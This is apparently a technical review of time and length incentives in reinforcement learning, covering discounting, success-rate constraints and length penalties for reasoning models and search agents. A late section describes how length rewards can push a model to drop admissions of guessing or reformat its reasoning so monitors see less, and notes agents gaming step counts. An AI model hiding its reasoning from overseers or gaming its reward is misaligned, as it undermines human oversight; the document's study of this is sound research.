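Suppose the best achievable success rate is 90% and the time incentive removes at most 30% of the reward for a success. If failed attempts earn no partial credit, the agent is guaranteed to succeed at least 63% of the time. If they can earn up to 0.5, the guarantee falls to 26%, and if they can earn 0.63 or more, there is no guarantee. The idle coding agent in *EvoTrainer* scored about 0.91, which is above that threshold.

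The bound also describes the best policy for the reward, which training may not find. If training ends with a policy whose return is $\delta$ below the best, its success rate is at least $(1-\varepsilon)\,p(B) - \delta$, but the designer rarely knows $\delta$. The bound applies only to the tasks on which the return is computed, so an agent with a high success rate in training can have a lower one on tasks it hasn't seen.

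### A bonus for using fewer rounds

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gap between training tasks and new ones. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on security exercises in disposable test systems, where a program checks whether each attempt has succeeded. An attempt has up to 20 rounds, and each round is one call to the model plus the tools it starts.

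The base reward was 1 for success and −1 for failure. One version added a bonus on success equal to the fraction of the 20 rounds left unused, a second added a bonus of at most 0.1 for low measured running time, and a third added both. By the reasoning above, the best policy under the round bonus succeeds on the training tasks at least two thirds as often as the most successful policy possible. Under the running-time bonus, it succeeds at least 95% as often.

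The table gives success rates on held-out exercises. The researchers saved the model every 100 training steps and selected one saved version for each reward. The first two columns of figures show the results for those versions.

| Reward | Within 5 rounds, selected version | Within 20 rounds, selected version | Within 20 rounds, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 50% | 88% | 83% |
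| With round bonus | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| With running-time bonus | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| With both bonuses | 63% | 87% | 79% |

The round bonus raised success within five rounds from 50% to 80%. But by the end of training, the model's success rate on held-out exercises was 8 points lower than that of the model trained on the outcome alone. Adding the round bonus to the running-time bonus also lowered success by 8 points, with no early gain to offset the loss.

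Success in training stayed high under every reward, so the models were losing the ability to handle unfamiliar cases. Normann and colleagues suggest that the models learned a shortcut from the round bonus. Both models trained with it often tried a familiar approach in the first round, before seeing any evidence that it would work. This saves rounds on exercises like those in training but wastes them on other exercises.

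The size of the effect is uncertain. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so a difference of 8 points is about 1.4 standard errors. The two comparisons together reach about two standard errors, but this ignores variation between training runs, and each reward seems to have had only one run. The round bonus was also up to ten times as large as the running-time bonus, and the researchers tried no other weights, so it is unclear whether the model did worse because the reward counted rounds or because the bonus was large. Stopping training earlier would have avoided the loss in this case, since the selected version with the round bonus succeeded 90% of the time.

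### Success first, speed second

Some designers want the agent to be as reliable as possible and to use speed only to choose between equally reliable policies. In a finite problem, a discount factor close enough to 1 has this effect.

The idea behind this is *Blackwell optimality*. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is the best policy for every discount factor from some point up to 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) summarise a proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. The expected return of a policy, as a function of the discount factor, is a ratio of two polynomials. The returns of two policies are therefore either identical at every discount factor or equal at only finitely many. Since there are only finitely many deterministic policies, their order stays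 the same above some discount factor less than 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* as a threshold above which every policy that is optimal for the discount factor used is also Blackwell-optimal.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, work out what the order is when success is all or nothing and attempts have a maximum length. Let $p$ be the success rate and $L$ the average length of successful attempts. For a discount factor near 1, the expected return is approximately

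$$G \approx p\,\big[\,1 - (1 - \gamma)\,L\,\big].$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the second term shrinks until any difference in $p$ outweighs it. If two policies have the same $p$, the one with the smaller $L$ scores higher. In the courier example, the robot takes the long route when $\gamma$ exceeds the 0.9906 threshold found above, and it would also prefer that route to a third one that has the same 98% success rate but takes 40 steps.

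The average $L$ leaves out failed attempts. Suppose two routes have the same success rate and take equally long when they succeed, but on one of them the robot searches for 80 steps before it fails. A discount treats them as equal, although the search drains the battery. Whether to count the cost of failed attempts is also a question in planning with unavoidable dead ends, which are states from which the goal can't be reached. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) developed the theory for such problems. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes two rules that put success first and cost second. One counts only the cost of successful attempts. The other also counts the cost of a failed attempt up to the point where the goal can no longer be reached, so it suits a battery-powered robot better.

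### Why the threshold is hard to use

The designer doesn't know in advance how close to 1 the discount factor must be. Suppose the courier's long route succeeds 98% of the time and a route that is 15 steps shorter succeeds 97.99% of the time. The robot takes the more reliable route only if the discount factor is above about 0.999993. Freire and Delgado prove that a high enough factor ranks any given pair of policies by success rate, but that no single factor does so for all problems. They prove the same for a fixed penalty for giving up.

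*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest bounds so far that depend on the size of the problem. They apply to problems with whole-number rewards and probabilities that are fractions with a known denominator. Without restrictions of this kind, no bound exists. Earlier work reviewed there shows that $1/(1 - \text{threshold})$ can grow like $2^{n/3}$ in the number of states $n$. With 60 states that is about a million, so even a small problem can need a discount factor within about a millionth of 1. These are worst cases, and the courier doesn't need a discount factor that close to 1, but the designer can't tell from the size of a task whether the task needs one.

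A discount factor that works for one task may also be too low for another. Ayoub and colleagues note that a single factor can be high enough for every task in a finite set, but the most demanding task determines how high it must be. Their result that a high enough factor exists also assumes a finite set of policies, and there may be no such threshold for an agent that can adjust its behaviour continuously. In the stopping problem above, the success rate $k/(k+\lambda)$ stays below 1 for every positive decay rate. A time limit restores the threshold. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent on the slow task uses all the time it has once the decay rate is below about 0.0031, and it then succeeds 86% of the time.

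Even if the designer knew the threshold, a discount factor very close to 1 would make it hard for the agent to learn which policy is faster. Suppose the courier has two routes that both succeed 98% of the time, one in 20 steps and the other in 35. With a factor of 0.99, their average returns differ by 0.11, and about seven trips on each route are enough for the difference to exceed two standard errors. With a factor of 0.9999, the difference is only 0.0015, and the courier needs about 70,000 trips on each route because the variation caused by occasional lost parcels is much larger than the reward for speed. Some algorithms also take longer to compute the best policy, because the number of iterations they need grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) adds that with finite numerical precision, a factor too close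 to 1 can lose the finer distinctions between policies, and it recommends a value above the threshold but not too close to 1.

Putting success strictly first may not be what the designer wants either. Freire and Delgado give the example of a person who has to cross a river above a waterfall. Swimming is risky near the waterfall but gets safer further upstream, and a bridge 10,000 metres upstream is completely safe. A strict success-first rule always sends the person to the bridge, even if swimming from 9,000 metres would almost never fail. They prove that such a rule can increase cost by an arbitrarily large amount for an arbitrarily small gain in success. Allowing success to fall by up to a small but definite amount avoids this, and it doesn't require knowing the threshold.

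### Discounting favours gambles on time

The strength of a time incentive also affects how the agent treats uncertainty about time. Suppose the courier can reach its destination by ferry or by land. The ferry trip is equally likely to take 1 step, if the ferry is about to leave, or 19 steps, if it isn't. The land route always takes 10 steps. Both routes always succeed and take 10 steps on average.

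With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected returns are

$$\text{ferry: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.9 + 0.9^{19}\right) \approx 0.52, \qquad \text{land: } 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35 .$$

The robot strongly prefers the ferry and would take that gamble over any certain arrival later than step 6. This is because an exponential curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so arriving nine steps early gains more than arriving nine steps late loses. Under a step cost or the maze reward, each step lowers the reward by the same amount, so the robot is indifferent between the two options.

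Economists call such a gamble, where the prize is fixed but its date is random, a time lottery. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, point out that anyone who maximises expected discounted utility, the standard model of such choices, must prefer the random date. In their experiment, which paid participants according to their choices, almost all of them violated this prediction. If the courier's customers are like those participants, a discount trains the robot to gamble when the customers would prefer a predictable delivery.

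The preference for the ferry is weak when rewards are discounted only slightly over the range of possible completion times. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ferry is worth 0.908 and the land route 0.904. The problem is more serious for agents that discount heavily or have very uncertain completion times. A designer who values punctuality can use a reward that falls slowly at first and faster later. If a delivery on step $T$ earns $1 - (T/20)^2$, the ferry is worth 0.55 and the land route 0.75.

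### Requiring a success rate

The courier's designer may find it hard to say how many steps a lost parcel is worth but easy to say that at least 95% of parcels must arrive. The designer can then require that success rate and minimise the number of steps among the policies that meet it. Robot planners have long worked this way. *Robust Combination of Local Controllers* (2013) minimises the cost of a robot's path subject to a minimum probability of success, because reaching the goal matters more than keeping the cost low. When the required probability is lower, the planner chooses a much shorter path through a risky gap between obstacles. In an example in *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints* (2017), a path that avoids any collision has an expected cost of about 33.7, compared with about 12.6 for a riskier path.

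The usual way to train an agent under such a requirement is to give success a price $\mu$ and adjust it as training goes on. The agent maximises

$$\mu\,p - (\text{average number of steps}),$$

and the algorithm raises $\mu$ while the measured success rate is too low and lowers it while the rate is higher than required. Early in training, when the agent fails often, the price climbs and success dominates. The pressure to hurry grows only after the agent has become reliable, so the designer doesn't have to guess when to introduce it.

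Suppose the courier's failed trips take as long as successful ones on the same route. The short route is then better when a delivery is worth less than $15/0.13 \approx 115$ steps, and the long route is better when it is worth more. Neither route succeeds exactly 95% of the time. The fastest way to meet the requirement is to take the long route on 77% of trips and the short route on the rest, which averages 31.5 steps. No fixed delivery value makes this mixture better than both routes. The algorithm's adjustments move this value back and forth across 115 steps, and the robot switches routes each time. The designer therefore has to check the final policy's success rate, not just the average over training.

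Language-model researchers have used the same idea. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) minimises a length budget for each question, subject to a minimum level of performance. While the model meets that level, the weight on performance stays small and the budget shrinks. *LACONIC* (2026) instead maximises task reward subject to a limit on the average number of tokens. Because the limit applies to the average, the model can use more tokens on hard problems and fewer on easy ones. This suits a designer with a fixed computing budget, but it sets no minimum success rate. If the courier has to average 25 steps, it can take the long route on only a third of its trips, and its success rate falls to 89%.

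A required success rate also has weaknesses. The agent gains nothing from exceeding it, so a courier that could deliver 98% of its parcels has reason to deliver only the required 95% if that saves time. The algorithm also has to estimate the success rate from a sample. Over 100 trips, the estimate of a true 95% rate has a standard error of about two points, so the weight on success changes partly by chance. An overall rate can also hide a group of tasks that the agent has abandoned. In the earlier example with town and farm addresses, successful town deliveries account for 76% of all parcels, so the courier can meet an overall requirement of 75% without attempting a single farm delivery. A separate requirement for each kind of address prevents this, provided the courier can meet the one for farms. If it can't, the weight on farm deliveries rises without limit.

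## Efficiency rewards in training language models

Time incentives are an obvious fit for language models that write out their reasoning before answering. These models produce tokens one after another, so a longer answer takes longer. Each new token also draws on all the text before it, and Ayoub and colleagues note that the computation grows with the square of the length. Li, Chen and colleagues report in *DRPO* (2025) that reasoning models can spend about 1,000 tokens adding 2 and 3, while other models need about ten.

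Reinforcement learning often makes attempts longer. In *CRISP*, Mo, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent and tested it on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. When they rewarded only correct answers, the average attempt grew from 11.5 to 31.0 turns, and accuracy rose from 17.6% to 36.2%. At least some of the extra turns were probably useful, so a designer can't simply cut attempts back to their old length.

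Some of the growth in answer length can come from the algorithm. GRPO usually divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. If two wrong answers have the same advantage, the update pushes down each token's probability four times as strongly in a 1,000-token answer as in a 4,000-token one. The division therefore favours long answers among wrong ones and short answers among correct ones, so it lengthens answers mainly where the model often fails.

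But training on the outcome alone, without any length reward, can also shorten answers. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, its average answer on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 4,119 tokens to about 3,000 with each of two algorithms. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, did the same with two 1.5-billion-parameter models, and their average answers fell from 6,612 to 6,061 tokens and from 4,522 to 4,182.

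Both teams limited answers to about 8,000 tokens during training. An answer that reaches the limit before giving a result earns nothing, so the limit is itself a time incentive, though only for long attempts. It probably explains part of the shortening. In one of Peng and colleagues' models, answers to competition problems got shorter while answers to GSM8K, a set of much easier school problems, grew from 1,683 to 1,921 tokens. In the other model both got shorter, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. Training with a length reward should be compared with the same training without it, because a comparison with the untrained model would include savings that would have happened anyway.

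### The main designs

The simplest design subtracts a small amount per token from the reward for a correct answer and gives a wrong answer 0. Other designs set a target length, adjust the penalty to the difficulty of the question, or discount the reward for correctness. The table shows an example of each, with illustrative constants. In these examples, the shortest correct answer in the group has $L_{\min} = 1{,}000$ tokens, and the model answers the question correctly in half of its attempts ($p = 0.5$).

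| Design | Correct answer of $L$ tokens | Wrong answer | Correct, 1,000 tokens | Correct, 4,000 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | $1 - L/8000$ | 0 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Target of 2,000 tokens | 1.5 up to the target, then 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Distance from the shortest correct answer | $2 - 0.001\,(L - L_{\min})$ | $-0.001\,\lvert L - L_{\min}\rvert$ | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
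| Penalty scaled to the success rate | $1 - pL/8000$ | $-pL/8000$ | 0.94 | 0.75 | −0.06 |
| Discount factor of 0.9999 per token | $0.9999^L$ | 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0 |

The third design breaks the intended ranking because a correct answer more than 2,000 tokens longer than the shortest one earns less than a short wrong answer. The formula and both constants come from the published method ShorterBetter, as Li and colleagues present it.

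Another published method, L1-Max, lets users set a target length in the prompt. With a target of 4,000 tokens and the constants Li and colleagues use, a correct answer earns the full reward up to about 2,300 tokens and half of it at the target. From about 5,700 tokens it earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. A bonus for meeting the target, as in the table's second row, is safer because correct answers that exceed the target still earn the full reward for correctness. But it does not reward shortening an answer that already meets the target.

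The scaled penalty, from a method called ALP, is meant to allow long reasoning on hard questions. The model rarely solves these, so $p$ is small and so is the penalty per token. ALP also applies the penalty to wrong answers.

Companies have used such rewards in their own models. Peng and colleagues cite Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 as an example of a length penalty with a preset strength, and Moonshot later used the decay described above for Kimi-Researcher. There is little evidence about other commercial models, so most of what follows comes from experiments on open models.

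### A penalty whose size cancels out

Suppose the model answers a question correctly four times, in 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and each token costs $c$. The mean reward is $1 - 2500c$ and the standard deviation is about $1118c$. The group-relative advantage of an answer with $L$ tokens is therefore

$$\frac{(1 - cL) - (1 - 2500c)}{1118c} = \frac{2500 - L}{1118}.$$

The per-token penalty $c$ cancels out, so the four advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether $c$ is a thousandth or a billionth of the reward. The spacing between the lengths cancels too, so correct answers of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 tokens get the same four advantages.

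Dividing by the standard deviation undermines the usual advice to keep the penalty small, because it can steer training away from the best policy for the reward. The bound in the previous section shows that this policy gives up very little success when the time incentive is tiny.

For example, suppose a question has a long solution of 2,000 tokens that is always right and a short one of 1,000 tokens that is right 60% of the time. With a penalty of one millionth per token, the long solution has an expected reward of 0.998 and the short one about 0.599. Now suppose the model nearly always writes the long solution, and one attempt in a group of eight uses the short one. If the short attempt is right, it has the highest reward by a margin of 0.001, and its advantage is +2.65. If it is wrong, its advantage is −2.65. On average it gets

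$$0.6 \times 2.65 - 0.4 \times 2.65 = +0.53,$$

so training makes the short solution more common.

The pressure weakens as the model writes the short solution more often, because more groups then contain a wrong answer, and in those groups the small differences in length hardly affect the advantages. If this were the model's only choice, the two effects would balance when it wrote the short solution about 15% of the time, for a success rate of about 94%. Cutting the penalty to a tenth would not recover the lost 6%. Real answers vary in length within each kind of solution, which reduces the effect.

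Li and colleagues' tests of ALP show that a very small penalty can be enough to shorten responses. They used penalties between a billionth and a ten-millionth per token. At the lowest setting, 3,000 extra tokens reduced the reward by at most 0.000003. They scored each method on an index of efficiency and accuracy. The index is the share of tokens saved, plus three times any relative gain in accuracy or minus ten times any relative loss. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.45 with the lowest penalty, which would be hard to reach without a substantial cut in length.

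Results got worse with each tenfold increase in the penalty, though all three settings would be equal if the penalty's size cancelled out exactly. A likely reason is that implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is a millionth, the advantages in the four-answer example are about half as large as they would be without it at the lowest penalty, and over 90% as large at the next.

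Peng and colleagues tested a linear penalty with GRPO on a model already trained with reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, its answers averaged 224 tokens at 77.2% accuracy, compared with 1,424 tokens and 87.2% for outcome-only training. On AIME 2025, which has hard competition problems, accuracy was 27.5% compared with 30.8%. The easiest benchmark lost the most percentage points, which fits the calculation above, because groups in which every answer is correct are most common on easy questions. The evidence is indirect, since the model trained only on competition problems and the outcome-only run used a different algorithm.

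### When a long correct answer counts against the model

When a group has both right and wrong answers, training can make a long correct answer less likely. Suppose three of four attempts are correct and use 1,000, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. Under the linear penalty in the table, their rewards are 0.875, 0.875 and 0.5, the wrong attempt gets 0, and the mean is 0.5625. The long correct answer falls below the mean, so its advantage is negative (−0.17).

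Li and colleagues consider this the root cause of the accuracy lost under length penalties. In their example, where three of six answers are correct, the penalty lowers the longest correct answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17.

Peng and colleagues trace the problem to the baseline. If a share $\rho$ of the group is correct and the correct answers have an average length $\bar L$, the advantage of a correct answer before the division is

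$$(1 - \rho) - c\,(L - \rho \bar L).$$

They argue that the formula should compare $L$ with the average correct length $\bar L$. Because wrong answers add nothing to the baseline, the formula instead compares $L$ with the smaller number $\rho \bar L$, so it penalizes correct answers for exceeding an artificially low standard. They call this the dilution of the length baseline.

Rearranging the formula makes the effect easier to see:

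$$(1 - \rho)(1 - c \bar L) - c\,(L - \bar L).$$

The second term is the comparison Peng and colleagues want. The wrong answers only shrink the first term, the credit for being correct. In the example, that credit falls from 0.25 to 0.1875, while the long answer loses 0.25 for its extra length. Even with an undiluted baseline, the long answer's advantage would be zero.

A correct answer can also get a negative advantage because the penalty is too strong, even when the algorithm is working as intended. Subtracting the group's mean, before the division, doesn't change which policy the reward favours. Under this penalty, a long correct answer is worth 0.5, the same as a short attempt with a 57% chance of success. If the model's average attempt earns 0.5625, the reward favours dropping the long solution.

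Negative advantages in mixed groups also probably do not explain all the losses Li and colleagues measured. They compared their method with six others, three of which they trained themselves, using groups of eight answers. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the best-scoring version of Arora and Zanette's method, one of these three, took at most 0.1 off the reward for a correct answer. This left a reward of at least 0.9, while the mean reward of any group with a wrong answer was at most 0.875. Under the best settings of the other two, ALP and HAPO, a correct answer lost less than 0.01. With all these settings, a correct answer could fall below the group's mean only if every answer in the group was correct.

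Groups in which all answers are right, or all are wrong, are a more likely source of the problem. ALP penalizes length in wrong answers, and HAPO does too when they are longer than the shortest correct answer found so far. So when every attempt fails, the shortest failure can get a large positive advantage, which may have happened when the coding agent in *EvoTrainer* collapsed. ALP and HAPO, which both divide by the standard deviation, also lost more than Arora and Zanette's penalty, which Li and colleagues trained without that division. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the index was −0.13 for ALP, −1.08 for HAPO and −0.03 for Arora and Zanette's penalty. The methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

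### Comparing correct answers only with each other

DRPO, Li and colleagues' remedy, keeps length out of the comparison between right and wrong answers. It raises the probability of every correct answer and lowers the probability of wrong ones, whatever their length. Each correct answer gets a weight

$$w = \frac{e^{\,r/\lambda}}{\text{mean of } e^{\,r/\lambda} \text{ over the correct answers}}, \qquad r = 1 - \frac{L}{\text{maximum length}}.$$

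With a maximum of 8,000 tokens and $\lambda = 0.5$, correct answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens get weights of 1.40, 1.09, 0.85 and 0.66. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights are 2.87, 0.82, 0.24 and 0.07. The weight of a long correct answer can fall close to zero but never becomes negative. The strength setting also works the same way when all the answers are correct.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, adding DRPO's length reward cut the average length from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.6% in relative terms. Arora and Zanette's penalty, at a strong setting, cut length by 38% and accuracy by 7.1%. On GSM8K, DRPO shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers from 1,563 to 356 tokens, and accuracy fell by 1.1%. On a set of logic puzzles, average length fell by a third with no loss of accuracy.

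Results were worse on hard problems. On AIME, the smaller model's index under the strongest DRPO setting was −0.73. Since the answers got shorter, accuracy must have fallen by more than 7% of its earlier value. Li and colleagues suggest that future work could put less pressure on the model to shorten its answers to harder questions. They also tried replacing the linear $r$ with two curves that fall slowly at first and faster later, which tended to give higher accuracy and longer answers.

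Peng and colleagues' method applies less pressure to shorten answers on harder problems. It computes one advantage for correctness over the whole group of attempts and another for length over the correct answers only. For the length advantage, it calculates how many standard deviations each correct answer's length is above or below the average correct length, then maps that number to a range from 0 to 1. It compares the result with the average for the other correct answers and multiplies the difference by the share of the group that is correct. The length pressure is therefore at a quarter of its full strength when two of eight attempts succeed, and at full strength when all eight do.

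The method weights the length part by $\beta$ and doesn't divide the total by a standard deviation, so $\beta$ doesn't cancel. With $\beta = 0.2$, the four correct answers in the earlier example get length advantages of about +0.08, +0.03, −0.03 and −0.08 instead of values up to 1.34. A correct answer can still get a negative total if $\beta$ is large and nearly the whole group succeeds.

| Model and training | Accuracy, GSM8K | Tokens, GSM8K | Accuracy, AIME 2025 | Tokens, AIME 2025 | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
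|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, outcome only | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 | 68.1% | 6,061 |
| First model, linear penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 | 64.6% | 4,747 |
| First model, Peng and colleagues' method | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 | 68.5% | 4,908 |
| Second model, outcome only | 87.2% | 1,424 | 30.8% | 7,994 | 72.5% | 4,182 |
| Second model, linear penalty | 77.2% | 224 | 27.5% | 6,437 | 68.3% | 2,981 |
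| Second model, Peng and colleagues' method | 86.9% | 672 | 29.8% | 6,109 | 72.2% | 3,095 |

Averaged over four benchmarks, the new method saved nearly as many tokens as the linear penalty and kept almost all the accuracy of outcome-only training. When Peng and colleagues allowed the first model up to 16 attempts at each problem, it still outperformed the untrained model, so the shorter answers had not obviously narrowed its range of solutions.

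The team also removed each part of the method in turn. Without the scaling by success rate, accuracy on AIME fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, while accuracy on the easier MATH500 hardly changed. When correct answers were compared with the whole group, accuracy was 25.4% on AIME and 86.5% on MATH500, against 26.5% and 86.2% for the full method. The main effect of this change was longer answers, at 11,111 tokens on AIME instead of 9,616. This counts against the dilution argument, which implies that the mixed baseline should put too much pressure on the model to shorten its answers.

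AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. In a separate test of the penalty's strength, accuracy on AIME ranged from 23.1% to 24.9%, below the 26.5% in the main result. Differences of a point or two on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence, but the 4.6-point loss without scaling is harder to attribute to noise.

### Discounting the reward for a correct answer

Ayoub and colleagues' theory, described in the previous section, predicts that a discount factor close enough to 1 shortens answers without reducing accuracy. Their training reward is

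$$\gamma^{K} \times \text{correctness} + \text{formatting reward},$$

where $K$ counts only the tokens of the reasoning. The final answer and the tags that mark the parts of the response carry no discount. When the team discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 points. The model sometimes left out tags that the checking program needed, or shortened the answer itself by dropping zeros from long numbers.

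A discount can also make a model stop reasoning altogether if the model changes too quickly. To prevent this, the team penalized the model for drifting from a recent copy of itself, which they refreshed at regular intervals. They also gave the discounted runs extra attempts per question where needed, because shorter answers provide less text to learn from.

They tried different discount factors and kept the one that gave the shortest answers without reducing training accuracy compared with using no discount. All runs used GRPO.

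| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discount | Tokens, no discount | Tokens, discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
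| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

A fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, gave answers 14% to 22% shorter. Its accuracy rose by 9.5 points on AMC 2023 and changed by less than a point on the other three benchmarks. The large gains on AMC amount to only a few problems, since the set has 40 and ten points is four. The results for the two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters are more reliable because they average over three training runs and ten evaluations of each.

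These models started with fairly short answers, which left less room for savings. The Qwen model used 218 tokens on GSM8K, far fewer than the roughly 1,900 that Peng and colleagues' first model used after outcome-only training. The selection rule also discards discounts that hurt training accuracy, so the experiment shows that a harmless discount existed for each model and training set, but not that one picked in advance would be harmless.

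In theory, accuracy may start to fall below a certain answer length, which depends on the model and the question. Ayoub and colleagues give no general figure for this length, but they varied the discount factor for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K. Smaller factors reliably shortened the answers, and strong discounts could lower accuracy. The strength of the discount therefore mattered, even though GRPO cancels much of its effect when every answer in a group is correct. This may be because some groups contain wrong answers, and in those groups a stronger discount does change the advantages.

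They advise using binary search to find the strongest discount that keeps training accuracy at the undiscounted level. But average accuracy can hide losses on hard questions, just as the courier's overall success rate hid its failures at farms.

### Fewer turns for search agents

For agents that search and use tools, the number of turns usually matters more than the number of tokens. *IterResearch* compares training with its discounted reward to the same training without a discount and to the model before reinforcement learning. Accuracy is the average over six benchmarks.

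| Training | Average turns | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successful attempts only | 16.45 | 45.5% |
| Then reinforcement learning, no discount | 19.13 | 48.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning, with discount | 18.04 | 49.1% |

Reinforcement learning without a discount added 2.7 turns to the average attempt. Adding the discount removed about 40% of that increase, so the agent used 5.7% fewer turns than with undiscounted training. Most of the difference in accuracy comes from one benchmark, where the discounted agent scored 71% instead of 67%. It scored one point lower on BrowseComp, so the discount seems to reduce turns slightly while keeping accuracy similar.

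The agent still made long attempts despite the discount. On 200 BrowseComp questions, with a limit of 2,048 turns, it used about 80 turns on average. Accuracy rose most steeply as the limit increased from 16 to 128 turns, so simply imposing a low limit would have lost many correct answers.

Mo and colleagues object that a penalty on every tool call suppresses useful searches along with wasted ones. Their method, CRISP, rewards a successful attempt for its share of useful steps. If a correct attempt has $K$ steps that contribute evidence and $T$ that don't, its reward is

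$$1 + \lambda\,\frac{K}{K + \alpha T},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus and $\alpha$ the weight of a wasted step. A wrong answer earns 0, so every success outranks every failure. With $\alpha = 1$, an attempt with ten useful and twenty wasted steps gets a third of the bonus, and one with ten useful and five wasted steps gets two thirds.

A large language model identifies useful steps by reading finished attempts backwards from the final answer. It marks a step as useful if the step provides or preserves evidence for the answer, or leads to a later step that does. A step doesn't count if later steps supply the same evidence more directly. Calling this model for every step of every training attempt would be too slow, so Mo and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce its judgments in a single reading.

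| Training | BrowseComp accuracy | BrowseComp turns | HLE-Verified accuracy | HLE-Verified turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.6% | 11.5 | 17.1% | 4.4 |
| Correctness only | 36.2% | 31.0 | 33.0% | 9.9 |
| Correctness, rewarding fewer tool calls | 29.4% | 21.2 | 31.9% | 4.6 |
| CRISP | 35.7% | 26.3 | 33.4% | 6.6 |

Compared with rewarding correctness alone, CRISP reduced turns by 15% on BrowseComp and by 33% on HLE-Verified, a set of difficult questions from many fields, while accuracy stayed within about half a point. Rewarding fewer calls of any kind saved more turns but lowered BrowseComp accuracy by nearly seven points. Training used 80% of the roughly 1,300 BrowseComp questions, leaving about 260 for testing. A single pass over those has a standard error of about three points, so the half-point difference is well within chance. The seven-point loss is probably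 real, but its size is uncertain.

CRISP's reward doesn't depend directly on the number of turns. Attempts with four or forty useful steps both get the full bonus if they have no wasted steps. Adding a useful step can even raise the reward of an attempt that contains wasted ones. With $K = 10$ and $T = 5$, splitting two of the searches into two useful steps each would raise the share from 67% to 71%. The rule against duplicate evidence is meant to exclude such padding, so the incentive depends on how well the model applies that rule.

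### Whether people can still check the reasoning

People and automatic monitors sometimes read a model's reasoning to find mistakes or to see whether the model guessed, cheated or ignored an instruction. A length reward depends on the number of tokens and whether the final answer is correct, so it can favour cutting text that a reader needs. For example, a sentence admitting that the model is about to guess adds tokens without making the guess more likely to be right, so the same guess earns a higher reward without it.

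There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. The experiments on DRPO, the difficulty-scaled penalty and discounting mainly measure accuracy and length, and a model can stay accurate while leaving out steps that someone else would need to verify the answer.

Li and colleagues examined individual answers after DRPO training and report that the model still reconsidered its work but went back and forth less often. That is encouraging, but a handful of cases can't show whether a monitor would miss more problems. The results were less encouraging when Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response, because the model dropped tags and zeros that someone needed. Exempting that text from the discount solved the problem, but only because the team knew in advance which tokens to protect. Within the reasoning, no tag marks the sentences a monitor will need. The merged paragraphs under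 Step Pruner also show that a model can change how it lays out its reasoning so that fewer steps are counted.

A search agent's record of searches often lets a reader check its answer. If the reward depends only on the outcome, a correct guess earns as much as a correct answer with sources, and if every call is also penalized, the guess earns more. CRISP gives the agent some reason to keep the steps that support its answer, which may also help a reader, but Mo and colleagues designed it to save turns and judged it by turns and accuracy. To find out whether length pressure makes a model harder to monitor, researchers could plant known errors or forbidden shortcuts in a set of tasks and compare how many a monitor catches before and after the training.

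## Why a stand-in reward drifts from the intended outcome

Tokens, turns and steps are easy to count, but few people want a low count for its own sake. The count usually stands for something else, such as cost or a customer's waiting time. A low count may also be evidence that the agent is skilled, just as a courier who knows the town finds the address quickly, or that it isn't repeating itself.

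This difference matters once training rewards a low step count. Driving uses battery charge, so a courier robot that drives for fewer steps saves charge no matter how it shortens the trip. But rewarding speed doesn't necessarily make the robot more skilled. Learning the town would make it faster, but so would leaving the parcel at the first door it reaches.

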